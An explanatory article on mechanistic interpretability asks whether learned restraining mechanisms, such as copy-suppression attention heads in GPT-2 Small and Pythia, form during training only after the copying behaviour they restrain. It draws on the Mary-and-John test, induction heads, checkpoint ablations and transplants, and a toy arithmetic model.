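# Whether AI models learn to restrain a behaviour only after they have learned the behaviour

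## What it means for one learned mechanism to restrain another

A language model is a neural network that assigns a probability to every possible next word of a text. During training, the network develops many internal parts that nobody designed, and some have opposing effects. One part may raise the chance that the model repeats a name from earlier in the text, while another lowers it. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, the study of how the internal parts of trained networks produce their outputs, have begun to ask whether the restraining part forms after the behaviour it restrains. The answer would matter for AI safety because developers train most safety behaviour, such as refusing harmful requests, into models that already have their abilities.

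The clearest case involves copying. A name that has appeared once in a story will probably appear again, so training produces parts of a model that raise the probability of names already in the text. Copying sometimes leads to errors. After "All's fair in love and", it makes a second "love" likely, when the right word is "war". *Copy Suppression* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2023) describes a part of GPT-2 Small, an early OpenAI model, that mainly corrects such errors. When earlier parts of the network predict a word that is already in the text, this part lowers that word's score.

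### Training, heads and logits

Text enters a model as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each training step, the model computes a probability for every possible next token, and the training program then adjusts the network's weights slightly to make the actual next token more probable. The loss measures the model's error, and it is higher when the model gave the actual next token a lower probability. Nobody sets copying or the restraint of copying as a goal, but either can form if it lowers the loss.

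Most current models are transformers, networks built as a stack of layers. Each layer contains a feed-forward block and several attention heads, which move information from earlier tokens to the current one. A head divides a fixed amount of attention among the tokens so far and adds a mixture of what it finds there to the model's internal state at the current position. Each layer adds the outputs of its heads and feed-forward block to the state it receives, rather than replacing that state (Barez, Wu and colleagues, *Understanding AI from the Inside*, 2026). From the final state, the network computes a score for each candidate next token, called a logit, and then turns the logits into probabilities. One head can therefore raise a token's logit and another can lower it again, and the model's output reflects roughly the sum.

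In pretraining, developers train a model on a huge body of general text to produce a base model. Post-training then turns the base model into an assistant. Some developers save copies of the weights during training, called checkpoints, which researchers can use to study a mechanism as it forms.

### The sentence about Mary and John

Much of the evidence on copying and restraint rests on one small test, indirect object identification (IOI). The model receives an unfinished sentence, for instance "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". It should pick Mary, whom the sentence names once, over John, whom the sentence names twice. Researchers score it by the logit difference:

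logit difference = logit(Mary) − logit(John)

A positive value means the model gives Mary a higher probability than John. A difference of 1 makes Mary about 2.7 times as probable as John, and a difference of 3 makes her about 20 times as probable. *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022), which introduced the test, reports an average difference of 3.56 for GPT-2 Small. The model gave the correct name the higher probability in 99.3% of sentences.

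Wang and colleagues also traced how the model does this. Some heads detect that John has occurred before. Others, which they named S-inhibition heads, use that signal to steer attention away from John. The name mover heads then copy whichever name they attend to, which by then is mostly Mary. The restraint in this circuit acts before the copying, by changing which name the name movers attend to rather than how strongly they copy.

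Wang and colleagues also found two heads that lowered the logit of the name that the name movers had raised, and so worked against the correct answer. They guessed that these heads hedge against confident mistakes. McDougall and colleagues later explained them as copy suppression, a general correction for overconfident copying that happens to hurt on this test. The same kind of head helps on this test in Pythia, a family of open models that EleutherAI released with their checkpoints. *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale* (Tigges, Hanna and colleagues, 2024) reports that both names already have high scores when the suppression heads act, and that these heads mainly lower the score of the name that occurs more often, which is John.

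A restraining mechanism is a learned part of a network that lowers the output of another learned part or keeps it from acting, so it need not improve the answer in every case. Both kinds of restraint occur in the Mary and John circuit.

### Absent, erased or held back

Suppose a model never completes the sentence with John. It may never have learned to copy the repeated name, it may have learned to and then lost the machinery in further training, or it may still have the machinery while another part of the network suppresses it. These cases look the same from outside, but the difference matters a lot for safety because a suppressed behaviour can return when the restraint fails. Barez and colleagues make this distinction between two ways of trying to keep dangerous knowledge out of a model. If developers filter the relevant texts out of the pretraining data, the model never acquires the knowledge.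 If they try to make a finished model unlearn it, they may suppress the behaviour but leave the knowledge in place.

To test whether one mechanism restrains another, researchers remove the suspected restraint, which is called ablation, and see whether the behaviour comes back. A crude ablation sets a component's output to zero, but later layers may depend on that component's usual output, so this can disturb far more than the function being studied. Wang and colleagues got noisy results this way, so they instead replaced the output with its average over many other sentences. This removes what varies between sentences, such as which name an attention head is copying, and keeps what is constant.

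Dahiya and Blondin (2026), in *Copying Before Suppression*, applied a test of this kind to the Pythia model with 160 million parameters. After full training, its average logit difference was 3.79. Replacing the output of one head, L8H9 (head 9 in layer 8), with an average lowered the difference by 2.66. So the finished network still had a pull towards John, and this head had been offsetting a good part of it. But the model still chose the right name, Mary, in 78% of sentences after the replacement, so other parts must contribute as well.

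A positive result like this one is stronger evidence than a negative one. When Wang and colleagues ablated all three main name movers in GPT-2 Small at once, they expected the model to fail, but the logit difference dropped by only 5% because backup heads, which had done little before, took over the copying. Suppression heads also hide the effect of the ablation, since with the copiers gone they have nothing left to suppress and their negative contribution shrinks. McDougall and colleagues attribute 39% of the self-repair in this setting to that effect. A component may therefore have been active even if ablating it changes nothing, and a behaviour that does not return after one ablation may still have a second restraint on it. Ablating a finished model also cannot show whether a behaviour was never learned or was learned and then erased, because it does not return in either case, so distinguishing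 the two requires earlier checkpoints.

Activation patching is a related way to find which internal state causes the output. The researcher runs the model on one sentence and swaps in a state computed on another. Dahiya and Blondin, for instance, replaced the state at the second "John" with the state at the third name from a sentence in which Alice gave the drink, then let the rest of the computation run as normal. If the output changes, the model was using something in that state. The method shows where the information is, but not which piece of it mattered, because it swaps the whole state.

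### Three meanings of "later"

The claim that restraint comes later is ambiguous, and people easily confuse its meanings. The question of order is about whether restraint comes later in training, meaning that a model at an early checkpoint has the behaviour but not the restraint.

"After" can also mean later in the network. The copy-suppressing head of McDougall and colleagues is in layer 10 of a model with layers numbered 0 to 11. It could hardly be near the bottom, since it acts on predictions that other layers have already made. But this is the order of steps within a single computation, which the model repeats for every token. A suppressing head's depth is not evidence of when it formed, because training adjusts all the layers at every step and a head near the top may form before one near the bottom. Xu (2026), in *When Do Attention Circuits Form?*, gives an example from OLMo 1B, an open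 model with about one billion parameters. Attention sinks, which are heads that place their unused attention on the first token, appeared in layer 4 after 10 billion tokens of training and in layer 2 only after 264 billion.

Finally, "later" can refer to the stage of training. Post-training follows pretraining, so any behaviour that first appears in post-training is late in this sense. But its mechanism may have formed much earlier, if post-training only put existing parts of the model to a new use.

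### How to date a mechanism

One can date the learning of a mechanism in at least three ways. The first is by when the behaviour appears in tests of the model's checkpoints. The second is by when an attention head first shows the attention pattern that its function requires. The third is by the first checkpoint at which ablating the head makes a difference.

For L8H9 in the small Pythia model, the first two dates fall close together. At step 2,000 of training, the head placed less than 1% of its attention on the second "John". At step 3,000, as the model's answers began to improve, that share was 85%, and at the end of training it was 93%. Dahiya and Blondin also measured how strongly the head's output lowers John's logit. This effect grew more slowly, from almost nothing at step 2,000 to 1.3 at step 3,000, about a fifth of its final value of 6.2. The drop of 2.66 after ablation was measured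 at the end of training, so it shows that the head matters in the finished model but not when it began to matter.

Behaviour tends to change later than the internal signs of a mechanism. In *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining*, Aoyama, Wilcox and Schneider (2025) tracked a copying mechanism by its attention pattern, its contribution to the logits and how often the model completed a repeated sequence. The completion rate always jumped after the other two measures did. Some of this lag comes from measuring behaviour by accuracy, which counts a token only when the model ranks it first. A model can therefore raise the right token from the bottom of a 50,000-token vocabulary to second place without any gain in accuracy. When Aoyama and colleagues measured the token's average rank instead, the change appeared earlier.

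A head can also lose its attention pattern and still matter to the model. Xu followed a head in OLMoE, a sparse relative of OLMo, that at first showed a classic copying pattern and had lost it completely by the end of training. Zeroing the head in the finished model still lowered accuracy by 3.1 percentage points on a copying test where the model scored only about 4 to 5% to begin with. The head had moved to another step of the same mechanism, detecting that a token had occurred before. In Pythia 1B, by contrast, three heads that lost the pattern did become useless. Removing them lowered the score by 10 points when they formed but had no effect at the end of training. When the pattern and the ablation disagree, the ablation is the better guide to what the head does for the model, subject to the reservations above about backup heads.

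All of these dates depend on how often the developers saved a checkpoint. Pythia has 154 checkpoints per model, with eleven up to step 512 and then one every 1,000 steps up to step 143,000. Tigges and colleagues' figures imply that these later checkpoints are about 2.1 billion tokens apart, since each step covers about 2.1 million tokens. If copying and its suppression both appear between two neighbouring checkpoints, no saved model will have one without the other, so we can't tell which came first. This is why Dahiya and Blondin also used a separately trained model with a checkpoint every 50 steps around the critical period. The problem is worse in other model families. OLMoE's first public checkpoint comes after 20 billion tokens, and Xu found that copying heads were already in place by then.

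### Induction heads, the model case

The induction head is the best-known mechanism whose appearance during training has been dated. If the text contains A followed by B, and A occurs again, the induction head raises the logit of B. This requires two attention heads in different layers. The first copies information about the previous token into each token's state. The second, the induction head itself, can then attend to the token that followed the last A and copy it.

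Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, followed 34 transformers through training and found that induction heads appear suddenly, between about 2.5 and 5 billion tokens into training. In the same period the models became much better at using long contexts, as measured by how much lower the loss is at the 500th token of a text than at the 50th. This difference rose from under 0.15 to about 0.4 nats (the natural-log unit of loss) and then stayed there. The overall loss curve has a visible bump at this point. Researchers call such a rapid change in behaviour or structure a phase transition. One-layer models, which cannot form the two-step circuit, showed none of these changes.

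Olsson and colleagues compared models' predictions on the opening of *Harry Potter* before and after the transition. The models got better at predicting repeated names such as "The Dursleys" but worse at predicting the first mention of "Mrs Potter". "Mrs" had so far come before "Dursley", so the new heads predicted "Dursley" again. Copy suppression corrects this kind of mistake, which arose along with the useful mechanism.

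Olsson and colleagues acknowledged that induction heads and better use of context could appear together without one causing the other. They had only 15 points in time for their large models, and some third change, such as the network learning to combine layers at all, might have produced both. To address part of this concern, they altered the architecture so that a single layer could form the circuit, by mixing the previous token's key into each token's key (the vector by which heads find it). One-layer models then acquired the ability they had lacked, and deeper models made the transition earlier. In small models, knocking out the induction heads removed much of the effect. For large models, the evidence remained correlational.

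Later work has changed the picture in several respects. The date is not a constant. Aoyama and colleagues found that two training settings predict it very well (a correlation of .986), namely batch size B, the number of text samples per step, and context size C, the length of each sample in tokens:

tokens at transition ≈ T × B^0.63 × C^0.38

T has the same value for every fitted model, from 50 million to 7 billion parameters. By this formula, doubling the batch size makes the transition happen after about 55% more tokens but about 23% fewer steps. "Early" and "late" in one run therefore can't be applied directly to another, though the order of two events within a run is unaffected. Whether the heads form at all depends largely on how often and how reliably word pairs repeat in the data.

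Researchers have also examined the suddenness of this change. *What needs to go right for an induction head?* (2024) confirmed in a controlled task that the sharp fall in loss happens as the circuit forms. *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* (2025) used a minimal model in which three parameters make up the induction head and their growth causes the drop in loss. But Barez and colleagues point to experiments in which many heads develop gradually and only their combined effect looks abrupt.

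A restraint is hard to date because different heads may carry it out at different points in training. In the three models that Xu studied, copying appeared early and stayed, but the heads that first carried it out overlapped with the final set by only about a third. Tigges and colleagues saw a name-moving head in the 160-million-parameter Pythia take on its role at about 4 billion tokens and drop it at 30 billion, while the model went on solving the task in the same way. Dahiya and Blondin picked the strongest suppressing head in the finished model and traced it backward. This shows when that head began suppressing, but not necessarily when suppression began, since another head may have done it earlier and then stopped. The model's answers limit how much this can matter in their case, because at the early checkpoint it favoured John more often than not, so any earlier restraint must have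 been too weak to prevent that.

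## The case that a restraint must form after the behaviour

Finding when two mechanisms formed during training shows their order, but not whether that order was necessary. One argument that it was necessary is that if one mechanism works by correcting another's output, there is nothing to correct until the other makes errors, so training cannot build the correction before then. How far this argument holds depends on what the restraining mechanism responds to. Copy suppression is a good first case because researchers have worked out in some detail what it responds to.

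### How copy suppression works in GPT-2 Small

McDougall and colleagues studied head 7 in layer 10 of GPT-2 Small, L10H7 for short. They describe copy suppression in three steps:

1. Earlier layers predict a token that already appears in the text.
2. L10H7 attends back to the earlier occurrence of that token.
3. The head's output lowers the token's logit.

After "All's fair in love and", head L10H7 lowers the model's prediction of a second "love", which leaves "war" ahead. Without L10H7, the model completes the phrase as "love and love", as McDougall, Conmy and Rushing explain in *All's Fair in Love and Love*, a companion post to the paper. This does not depend on the meaning of the proverb. The same head lowers a second "Adobe" after "Millions of Adobe users picked easy-to-guess", where the right next word is "passwords".

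McDougall and colleagues checked this description on ordinary text by sampling from the 5% of tokens on which the head helped most, which account for half of its benefit to the loss. In 80% of the sample, the copied token was among the model's ten most likely predictions before the head acted, among the two tokens the head attended to most, and among the ten whose logits the head lowered most. The head's weights also fit the description. For 95.7% of the vocabulary, predicting a token draws the head's attention to that token more than to any other. For 84.7%, attending to a token makes its logit one of the ten that the head lowers most.

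They then deleted everything the head does except copy suppression. They kept its output only where it attended to tokens that the model was already predicting strongly, and only the part that lowered those tokens' logits. They compared the effect on the model's predictions with the effect of ablating the whole head:

share explained = 1 − (change with only copy suppression left ÷ change with the whole head ablated)

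Copy suppression explained 76.9% of the head's effect on predictions, measured by KL divergence, a standard measure of how far one set of probabilities is from another. Using the size of the change in loss on each token instead, the figure was 45%. The head lowers the loss on average, but it made predictions worse on almost as many tokens as it improved.

Other tests also show that heads like L10H7 respond to a token being both predicted and present, whether or not the prediction is right. When a sequence of random tokens repeats, L10H7 suppresses the token that an induction head would promote. It does this more strongly than any other head in GPT-2 Small, and it is also the strongest suppressor on the Mary and John sentences. *Tracing Facts or Just Copies?*, by Campregher and colleagues, examined heads that help a model give a true answer when its context contains a false one. It found that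 these heads suppress copying in general, and that strengthening them could also suppress correct facts.

### Suppression weakens when the copying is gone

The argument that suppression must form after copying requires suppression to depend on copying. In trained models it does, at least on the Mary and John sentences. McDougall and colleagues attribute 39% of self-repair, in which later parts of a network make up for an ablated one, to copy suppression. This share comes from L10H7 and a similar head in layer 11, which lower Mary's logit less once the name movers are ablated. Backup heads respond in the opposite way, attending less to a name while the name movers are predicting it and more after the ablation.

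In another experiment, McDougall and colleagues replaced only the input that the two suppressing heads received from the name movers, using activations from sentences about other people. Normally these heads attend more to Mary than to John. That difference fell to 0.08 for L10H7 and close to zero for the other head, so the name movers' output was directing the suppression.

Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, looked for the same effect on general text and in several model families. In their simple example, an early component adds 1 to a token's logit and a later one responds by subtracting 0.7, for a net effect of 0.3. If a researcher ablates the early component, the later one has nothing to respond to, so the logit falls by 0.3 instead of 1. Rushing and Nanda found individual neurons in the feed-forward blocks that behave like this. Different neurons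 did so on different texts, and for one head, no neuron was among the ten most active in self-repair on more than 16% of the tokens they examined. So this kind of restraint also occurs outside attention heads and in models other than GPT-2 Small.

But self-repair can happen without a learned restraint switching off. Before computing the logits, a transformer rescales its final state to a standard size. Ablating a head usually makes that state smaller, so the rescaling magnifies what is left. By Rushing and Nanda's rough estimate, this alone makes up for around 30% of a head's direct effect, and no part of the network had to learn to compensate.

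L10H7 also responds to something other than the predicted token. When McDougall and colleagues let its attention depend only on the part of the model's state that encodes the prediction, they recovered just 25% of its effect. Allowing for similar words, such as plurals, and fitting a correction for every token raised this to 61%. They could not identify the remaining signal. On the Mary and John sentences, much of this signal also came from the name movers, so L10H7 still depends on copying.

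### Why such heads might form

None of this shows why training produced the head. McDougall and colleagues offer three theories, which they call speculative, and suggest a test on checkpoints for each.

One theory is that suppressing heads reduce overconfidence. When a model is already nearly certain of a token, raising its logit further barely lowers the loss if the token is right but increases it a lot if the token is wrong. L10H7 reduces overconfidence more than any other head in the model. McDougall and colleagues suggest testing whether that is why it formed by examining checkpoints at which the head is just appearing. If the theory is right, the head should help most on texts where the model gave a wrong token very high probability.

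Another theory is that these heads suppress naive copying. Most words become more likely once they have appeared in a text, so early heads may learn to copy them indiscriminately, and later heads may form to correct the excess copying. The proposed test is whether the suppressing heads appear at the same time as the copying heads. That timing would connect the two mechanisms, but the prediction is looser than the claim that suppression comes second.

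The remaining theory is that suppressing heads form to cancel a side effect of GPT-2's design. GPT-2 uses the same matrix to embed tokens and to compute logits, which by itself tends to make a model predict the current token again. If the theory is right, the heads should attend mostly to the current token early in training. However, Pythia models use separate matrices and still have such heads, though weaker ones, so this can't be the whole explanation.

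The finished head's behaviour cannot show which of these theories is right. For instance, L10H7 hardly suppresses function words such as "of" and "the", but all three theories predict this. McDougall and colleagues also warn that the reason a head formed may differ from the main way it helps the finished model. In the companion post, they say they are still not sure why models have whole heads dedicated to lowering predictions, and suggest tracking such heads through the training of Pythia and Stanford's versions of GPT-2.

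Some independent evidence suggests that crude repetition comes early. *What Happens During the Loss Plateau?* (2025) examined transformers that make no visible progress on a task for a long time before improving abruptly. During the plateau, their outputs were strongly biased towards repeated tokens. This bias rose quickly at the start of training and faded later. But the networks' internal states for different tokens had also become nearly identical, which could cause repetition without any copying head, so the fading is not evidence that a suppressor formed. Dahiya and Blondin give more direct evidence from Pythia, where copying already did harm while the later suppressor was barely active. They leave open why training produced that order.

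### The learning argument as a small model

A few lines of arithmetic make the argument about order precise. The model below is an illustration, and its numbers do not come from any real network. Let p be the probability that a model gives to repeating an earlier word:

p = sigmoid(b + c − s·c)

The sigmoid function turns a logit into a probability. The baseline b is the word's logit before any copying, c is the amount that the copier adds, and s is the fraction of that amount that the suppressor takes away. Let q be the true frequency with which the word repeats. Under the usual training loss, each training step moves c and s in proportion to these quantities:

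push on c = (1 − s)(q − p)

push on s = c(p − q)

When c is zero, training does not push s in either direction, because there is no copying to reduce. Once copying exists, training pushes s up only where the model predicts repetition too often (p greater than q), and pushes it down where the model predicts repetition too rarely.

Suppose two kinds of context are equally common. In one, the earlier word repeats 80% of the time, and in the other only 10%. With b set to −2.94, the model starts by giving repetition a probability of 5%. The copier responds the same way in both contexts, but the suppressor is active only in the 10% context. The table shows the changes one at a time, and its last row shows the finished model with the suppressor ablated. Loss is in nats.

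| Stage | c | s | p in the 80% context | p in the 10% context | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before copying | 0 | 0 | 5% | 5% | 1.37 |
| Copier alone | 2.74 | 0 | 45% | 45% | 0.69 |
| Suppressor added | 2.74 | 0.73 | 45% | 10% | 0.54 |
| Both fully trained | 4.33 | 0.83 | 80% | 10% | 0.41 |
| Suppressor ablated | 4.33 | 0 | 80% | 80% | 0.99 |

The copier alone settles at 45%, the average of the two true frequencies. This halves the average loss but raises the loss in the 10% context from 0.35 to 0.62. Induction heads were similarly mixed on the opening of *Harry Potter*, where they helped with repeated names but hurt on "Mrs Potter". Training can then raise s to 0.73, which brings the 10% context back to its true frequency. Errors in that context then no longer limit the copier, and c can grow until the 80% context is right as well. The restraint forms after the behaviour and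 allows it to become stronger.

After the suppressor is ablated at the end of training, the model copies 80% of the time in a context where it copied 45% of the time before the suppressor formed. If safety training worked in the same way, removing its effects could expose a stronger tendency than the model had beforehand, but the studies of copying did not test this.

In real training, c and s would change together. The model's initial prediction of 5% is below the true frequency even in the 10% context, so training starts to increase s only when c passes 0.74. That is about a quarter of the strength at which the copier alone would settle, so suppression could begin well before copying levels off. The argument implies that copying starts first, but not that it finishes before suppression starts. The gap between the two starts might be too short to see in widely spaced checkpoints.

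The suppressor also needs information that the copier lacks. If it acted equally in both contexts, the pushes on it would cancel when the copier settled at 45%, because the model would be 35 points too low in one context and 35 points too high in the other. And if the copier could distinguish the contexts, it could add 4.33 in one and 0.74 in the other, and the network would reach the same loss without a suppressor. So the argument shows that this kind of restraint can form only after copying, not that it must form.

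### Where the argument fails

The model partly assumes its conclusion. Because s multiplies c, suppression can do nothing without copying. But a suppressor might read the text directly, recognise the 10% context, and subtract a fixed amount d there:

p = sigmoid(b + c − d)

push on d = p − q

Now the push no longer has c as a factor, so training can change d from the first step. The restraint still forms after the copying, though, because the model starts at 5% in a context where the true frequency is 10%, and d has no overestimate to correct until the copier raises p above 10%. A restraint that reads the input can come first only where the model already overestimates a word for some reason other than copying. For example, if b were −1, the model would start at 27%, and training would raise d before any copying existed.

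The word "the" may be a real example of a restraint that forms without a copying head to restrain. It is so common that a model can give it a fair probability everywhere before learning to use context, yet it almost never follows itself. A network can learn to lower the probability of "the" after "the" using only the current token.

The Mary and John circuit in GPT-2 Small contains both kinds of restraint. L10H7 responds to what the name movers predict. The S-inhibition heads that Wang and colleagues found respond to a signal that John has occurred twice, and they act before the name movers do. The argument from c = 0 applies much better to L10H7 than to the S-inhibition heads.

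The argument may not cover refusal well either. A model could recognise many harmful requests from their wording before any part of it has begun to predict a harmful answer. It could then learn to refuse requests it cannot carry out, provided it would otherwise have attempted an answer. This is an inference from the arithmetic, since the work on copy suppression did not examine refusal. If the inference is right, refusal comes late only because developers train it late.

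Even where copying does come first, the reason may be that networks learn whatever lowers the loss most and leave smaller gains for later. In *Incremental Learning of Sparse Attention Patterns in Transformers*, Yüksel, Alvarez Lucendo and Flammarion (2026) trained small transformers on artificial sequences in which each token depended on three groups of earlier positions of unequal importance. In the best solution, each of three attention heads attends to a different group. At training step 60, all three heads were attending to the most important group. By step 300, one had moved to the second most important, and by step 1,000 each head had its own group. This order appeared even though no part of the task restrains any other part. When Yüksel and colleagues made the groups equally important, the network learned one pattern first and then the other two together.

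In the worked example, the copier lowers the average loss by 0.69 and the suppressor then lowers it by a further 0.15, so this explanation predicts the same order as the dependence of s on c. A researcher cannot tell the two explanations apart by watching an ordinary training run. Dahiya and Blondin say the researcher would have to change the data, or interfere with copying during training, and then see what happens to suppression.

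### A test on a network that sorts lists

A much simpler network allows a partial test, because its suppressing head cannot take the copying head's output as input. Urdshals and Urdshals (2025), in *Structure Development in List-Sorting Transformers*, trained a transformer with one layer of attention heads and no feed-forward blocks to sort lists of numbers. Their standard version has two heads and sorts ten different numbers from 0 to 50. The right answer at each step is the smallest number in the list larger than the current one, so a head can solve the task by attending to that number and copying it.

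On lists with an average gap of 2.2 between neighbouring numbers after sorting, both heads began by copying. The network learned to sort within the first hundred or so training steps, while the heads still covered overlapping ranges of numbers. Each head then came to copy only in its own separate ranges. One head's ranges kept shrinking until they had almost disappeared. At that point, that head switched from copying to lowering the logits of the numbers it attended to, while the other head continued to copy. Both heads now acted across the whole range from 0 to 50.

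A suppressor can also form when the numbers are not closely spaced. On ordinary random lists, with an average gap of 4.7, the two heads stopped at dividing the numbers and no suppressor formed. But Urdshals and Urdshals found suppression on lists with an average gap of about 5.2 when they limited how much the gaps varied. With too little variation, one head nearly switched off, and with more, the heads divided the numbers as before. The average gap and its variation do not fully determine the outcome, because two sets of lists that nearly matched on both, one with 10 numbers per list and the other with 22, led to different arrangements. With three or four heads, one became a suppressor even on the ordinary random lists. The three-head network had learned to sort by step 133, but its suppressor formed only around step 5,859.

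Copying came first in these runs, as the argument predicts, but the suppressor could not have taken the copier's output as input, because both heads are in the same layer and run in parallel. They can still influence each other through training, since both add to the same logits and so share the same error. The same is true of the suppressor that subtracts d, where copying can still come first because it creates the errors.

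The suppressor in this network also differs in making the network more confident, whereas L10H7 makes GPT-2 Small less confident. When Urdshals and Urdshals ablated the sorting network's suppressor, the network sorted just as accurately, but the loss rose slightly and the probabilities became more spread out. They suggest that suppression adjusts confidence in whichever direction helps, and a network that always sorts correctly gains from being more certain. This can still fit the arithmetic, because only one number is correct at each step, so any probability on another number is too high. A head that suppresses the runners-up more than the right answer both corrects that excess and raises confidence.

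Urdshals and Urdshals explain the order differently. They trained with weight decay, which steadily shrinks weights that do not lower the loss enough to offset it. On simple lists a second copier adds little, so its weights shrink until it can no longer dominate in any range of numbers. It then lowers the loss most by making small corrections to the other head. In support of this, the weaker head's share of the total weight size cleanly separated the networks that divided the numbers between heads, those that suppressed, and those that nearly switched a head off. But they did not vary the strength of weight decay to see whether the boundaries between these groups moved. If they are right, suppression came second here because the suppressor was a copier that weight decay had weakened, which is not the reason the learning argument gives.

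The change was also easier to make than to undo. Urdshals and Urdshals took a network that had divided the numbers between its heads and trained it further on closely spaced lists, and it switched to copy suppression. Further training on ordinary random lists did not remove the suppressor from the network that had one.

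## Copying and its suppression followed through training

In the list-sorting network, the suppressor formed after the copying. Dahiya and Blondin looked for the same order in real language models. They used the Mary and John test to follow copying and its suppression through the training of three Pythia models, with 160 million, 410 million and 1 billion parameters. All three models preferred the wrong name for a period early in training. Copying was already making their answers worse then, while the head that later suppresses John was almost inactive.

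### A period of preferring the wrong name

An untrained model is about equally likely to choose either name, so its accuracy starts near 50%. In Pythia 160M, accuracy then fell to 31.7% at step 2,000, after about 4.2 billion tokens, before climbing to nearly 100%. It fell to 29.3% at the same step in the 410M model, and to 36.3% at step 1,000 in the 1B model.

The models were improving in other ways at the time. On a fixed sample of ordinary text, the 160M model's loss fell from 3.73 at step 1,000 to 3.14 at step 2,000 and 2.96 at step 3,000. Ignorance alone also would not explain accuracy below 50%, because a model that had learned nothing relevant would stay near 50%.

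The 160M model consistently favoured John over Mary at the low point, but this wrong preference would have been hard to notice in the model's own writing. It gave John an average probability of 2.4% and Mary 1.2%. In 98.7% of sentences, its most likely next token was neither name, so it would rarely have written "John" if it had completed each sentence with its most likely token.

The dip also appears in other training runs. *PolyPythias* (2025) released 45 further Pythia runs, and Dahiya and Blondin tested nine of them at the 160M size. Three differed from the original run in random seed, three in the order of training data and three in initial weights. Accuracy fell below 50% in all nine, to between 14.7% and 36.3%.

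The wording of the test does not explain the dip either. With new names and new sentence templates, the original 160M model still fell to 34.2%. It scored only 2.9% on 34 hand-written sentences with more varied grammar, and 7.5% with names two tokens long. Picking the worst checkpoint can make a dip look deeper than it is, so Dahiya and Blondin also picked the checkpoint using one set of names and tested it with another. They arrived at the same checkpoint.

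### What pulled the models towards John

Dahiya and Blondin first used activation patching to find which part of the sentence caused the problem. At step 2,000, replacing the 160M model's internal state at the second "John" raised the logit difference from −0.75 to +0.20. In the finished model, the same replacement lowered it from 3.79 to −0.33. A random vector of the same size had almost the same effect in both cases, so the effect came from losing the information at that position rather than from bringing in another name. Random replacement at the first "John", at "Mary" or at a nearby control word also had large effects, but their direction was the same at both checkpoints.

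The information at the second "John" therefore made the model perform worse early in training and better later. To find which part of the network was using this information badly, Dahiya and Blondin looked for attention heads that worsened the early model's performance.

Dahiya and Blondin replaced each head's output in turn at the low point. They kept a head if replacing it raised both Mary's probability and Mary's margin over two rivals, John and a third name that does not occur in the sentence. They ranked these heads on other sentences, fixed the set, and then measured its effect on sentences whose names and templates had played no part in the choice. If they had chosen and tested the heads on the same sentences, the heads might have looked harmful just because of how they were chosen.

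The choice of replacement also matters, because a head's output from another sentence may carry another name, which could outscore John. Dahiya and Blondin instead replaced each head's output with its average over many sentences in which no name repeats. This removed the head's information about the particular sentence without putting one rival name in its place. The logit difference rose by between 0.180 and 0.804 in all four models they tested, including the separately trained 160M model with more frequent checkpoints.

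This shows that the heads did harm, but not that they did it by copying. To test for copying, Dahiya and Blondin replaced only the heads' value vectors at the first "John" with those from a sentence that had a different name there. A value vector holds the information a head takes from a token it attends to. The second "John" stayed as it was, so if the heads had merely favoured whichever name repeats, they should still have favoured John. Instead, John's logit fell and the substituted name's logit rose by a similar amount.

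| Model at its low point | Heads in the set | Logit difference after averaging out the set | John's logit after the name swap | Substituted name's logit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 160M | 21 of 144 | +0.804 | −2.03 | +2.26 |
| Pythia 160M, separately trained | 12 of 144 | +0.180 | −0.48 | +0.55 |
| Pythia 410M | 17 of 384 | +0.285 | −0.73 | +0.75 |
| Pythia 1B | 22 of 128 | +0.381 | −0.36 | +0.42 |

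*All figures are changes from the unmodified model.*

The evidence is strongest for the original 160M model, where averaging out the copying heads had an effect about as large as the whole preference for John. In the 410M model, the effect was less than half as large as the preference, so other parts of the network probably contributed. These comparisons are rough because the sentences differed.

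Dahiya and Blondin also compared the chosen heads in the two 160M models with 200 sets of heads from the same layers, matched on properties such as how much they attended to each name. In the original model, the chosen set had an effect of 1.092 on these sentences, while the largest effect of any matched set was 0.056. In the separately trained model, the chosen set had an effect of 0.319 and the best matched set reached 0.316, so the chosen heads were unusual but not clearly different from the best alternatives.

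The early models seem to have copied names without any special preference for repeated ones, and John gained because the name appeared twice, giving two chances to copy it. If the models had detected the repetition and given the repeated name an extra boost, two mentions of John should have raised its logit by more than the sum of their separate effects. At every low point they raised it by less than that sum, with a shortfall of 1.05 in the original 160M model.

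### Tracing the suppressing head backward

Dahiya and Blondin chose the suppressing head in each finished model by replacing each head's output with its average and picking the head whose replacement lowered the logit difference most. This was L8H9 in the 160M model (a drop of 2.66), L12H12 in the 410M model (1.76) and L11H0 in the 1B model (1.59).

They then followed the same heads back through earlier checkpoints. L8H9's attention to the second "John" fell before it jumped. It was 0.047 at step 512, 0.021 at step 1,000 and 0.0088 at its low point, then rose to 0.849 a thousand steps later. Attention spread evenly over the 14 tokens of the example sentence would give each about 0.07, so at the low point the head was mostly attending to other tokens.

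Another experiment supports the reading that the head had to learn a different computation rather than strengthen the one it had. If the early head had been doing its later job too weakly, amplifying its output should have helped, but multiplying the output by 16 raised accuracy only from 31.7% to 36.3%.

The larger models show the same contrast in less detail. At 410M, the head's attention to the second "John" rose from 0.062 at the low point to 0.722 at step 3,000, then settled at 0.336. At 1B, Dahiya and Blondin measured it only at the low point (0.014) and at the end (0.527).

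### Putting the finished head into the early model

The trace shows when the head became active, but not whether its absence was why the early model failed. Dahiya and Blondin tested this by copying the finished head's weights into the same head of the early model. They left all the other weights alone and ran the model as normal, so the transplanted head had to work with whatever the early network gave it. They measured how far this moved the model towards its final performance:

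gap closed = (logit difference with transplant − logit difference at low point) ÷ (final logit difference − logit difference at low point)

| Model | Low point | With the finished head | End of training | Gap closed | Gap closed by eight other heads |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 160M | −0.75 | +0.85 | 3.79 | 35% | −5% |
| Pythia 410M | −0.70 | +1.88 | 3.09 | 68% | 11% |
| Pythia 1B | −0.54 | +0.98 | 3.23 | 41% | 6% |

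With this one head replaced, all three models preferred Mary on average, and accuracy rose to 69%, 89% and 81%. The last column is a control for whether any later weights would improve an early model. Transplanting eight randomly chosen heads did little. This control excluded the suppressor and the twenty heads that most strongly promoted the right name, because those might have helped for other reasons.

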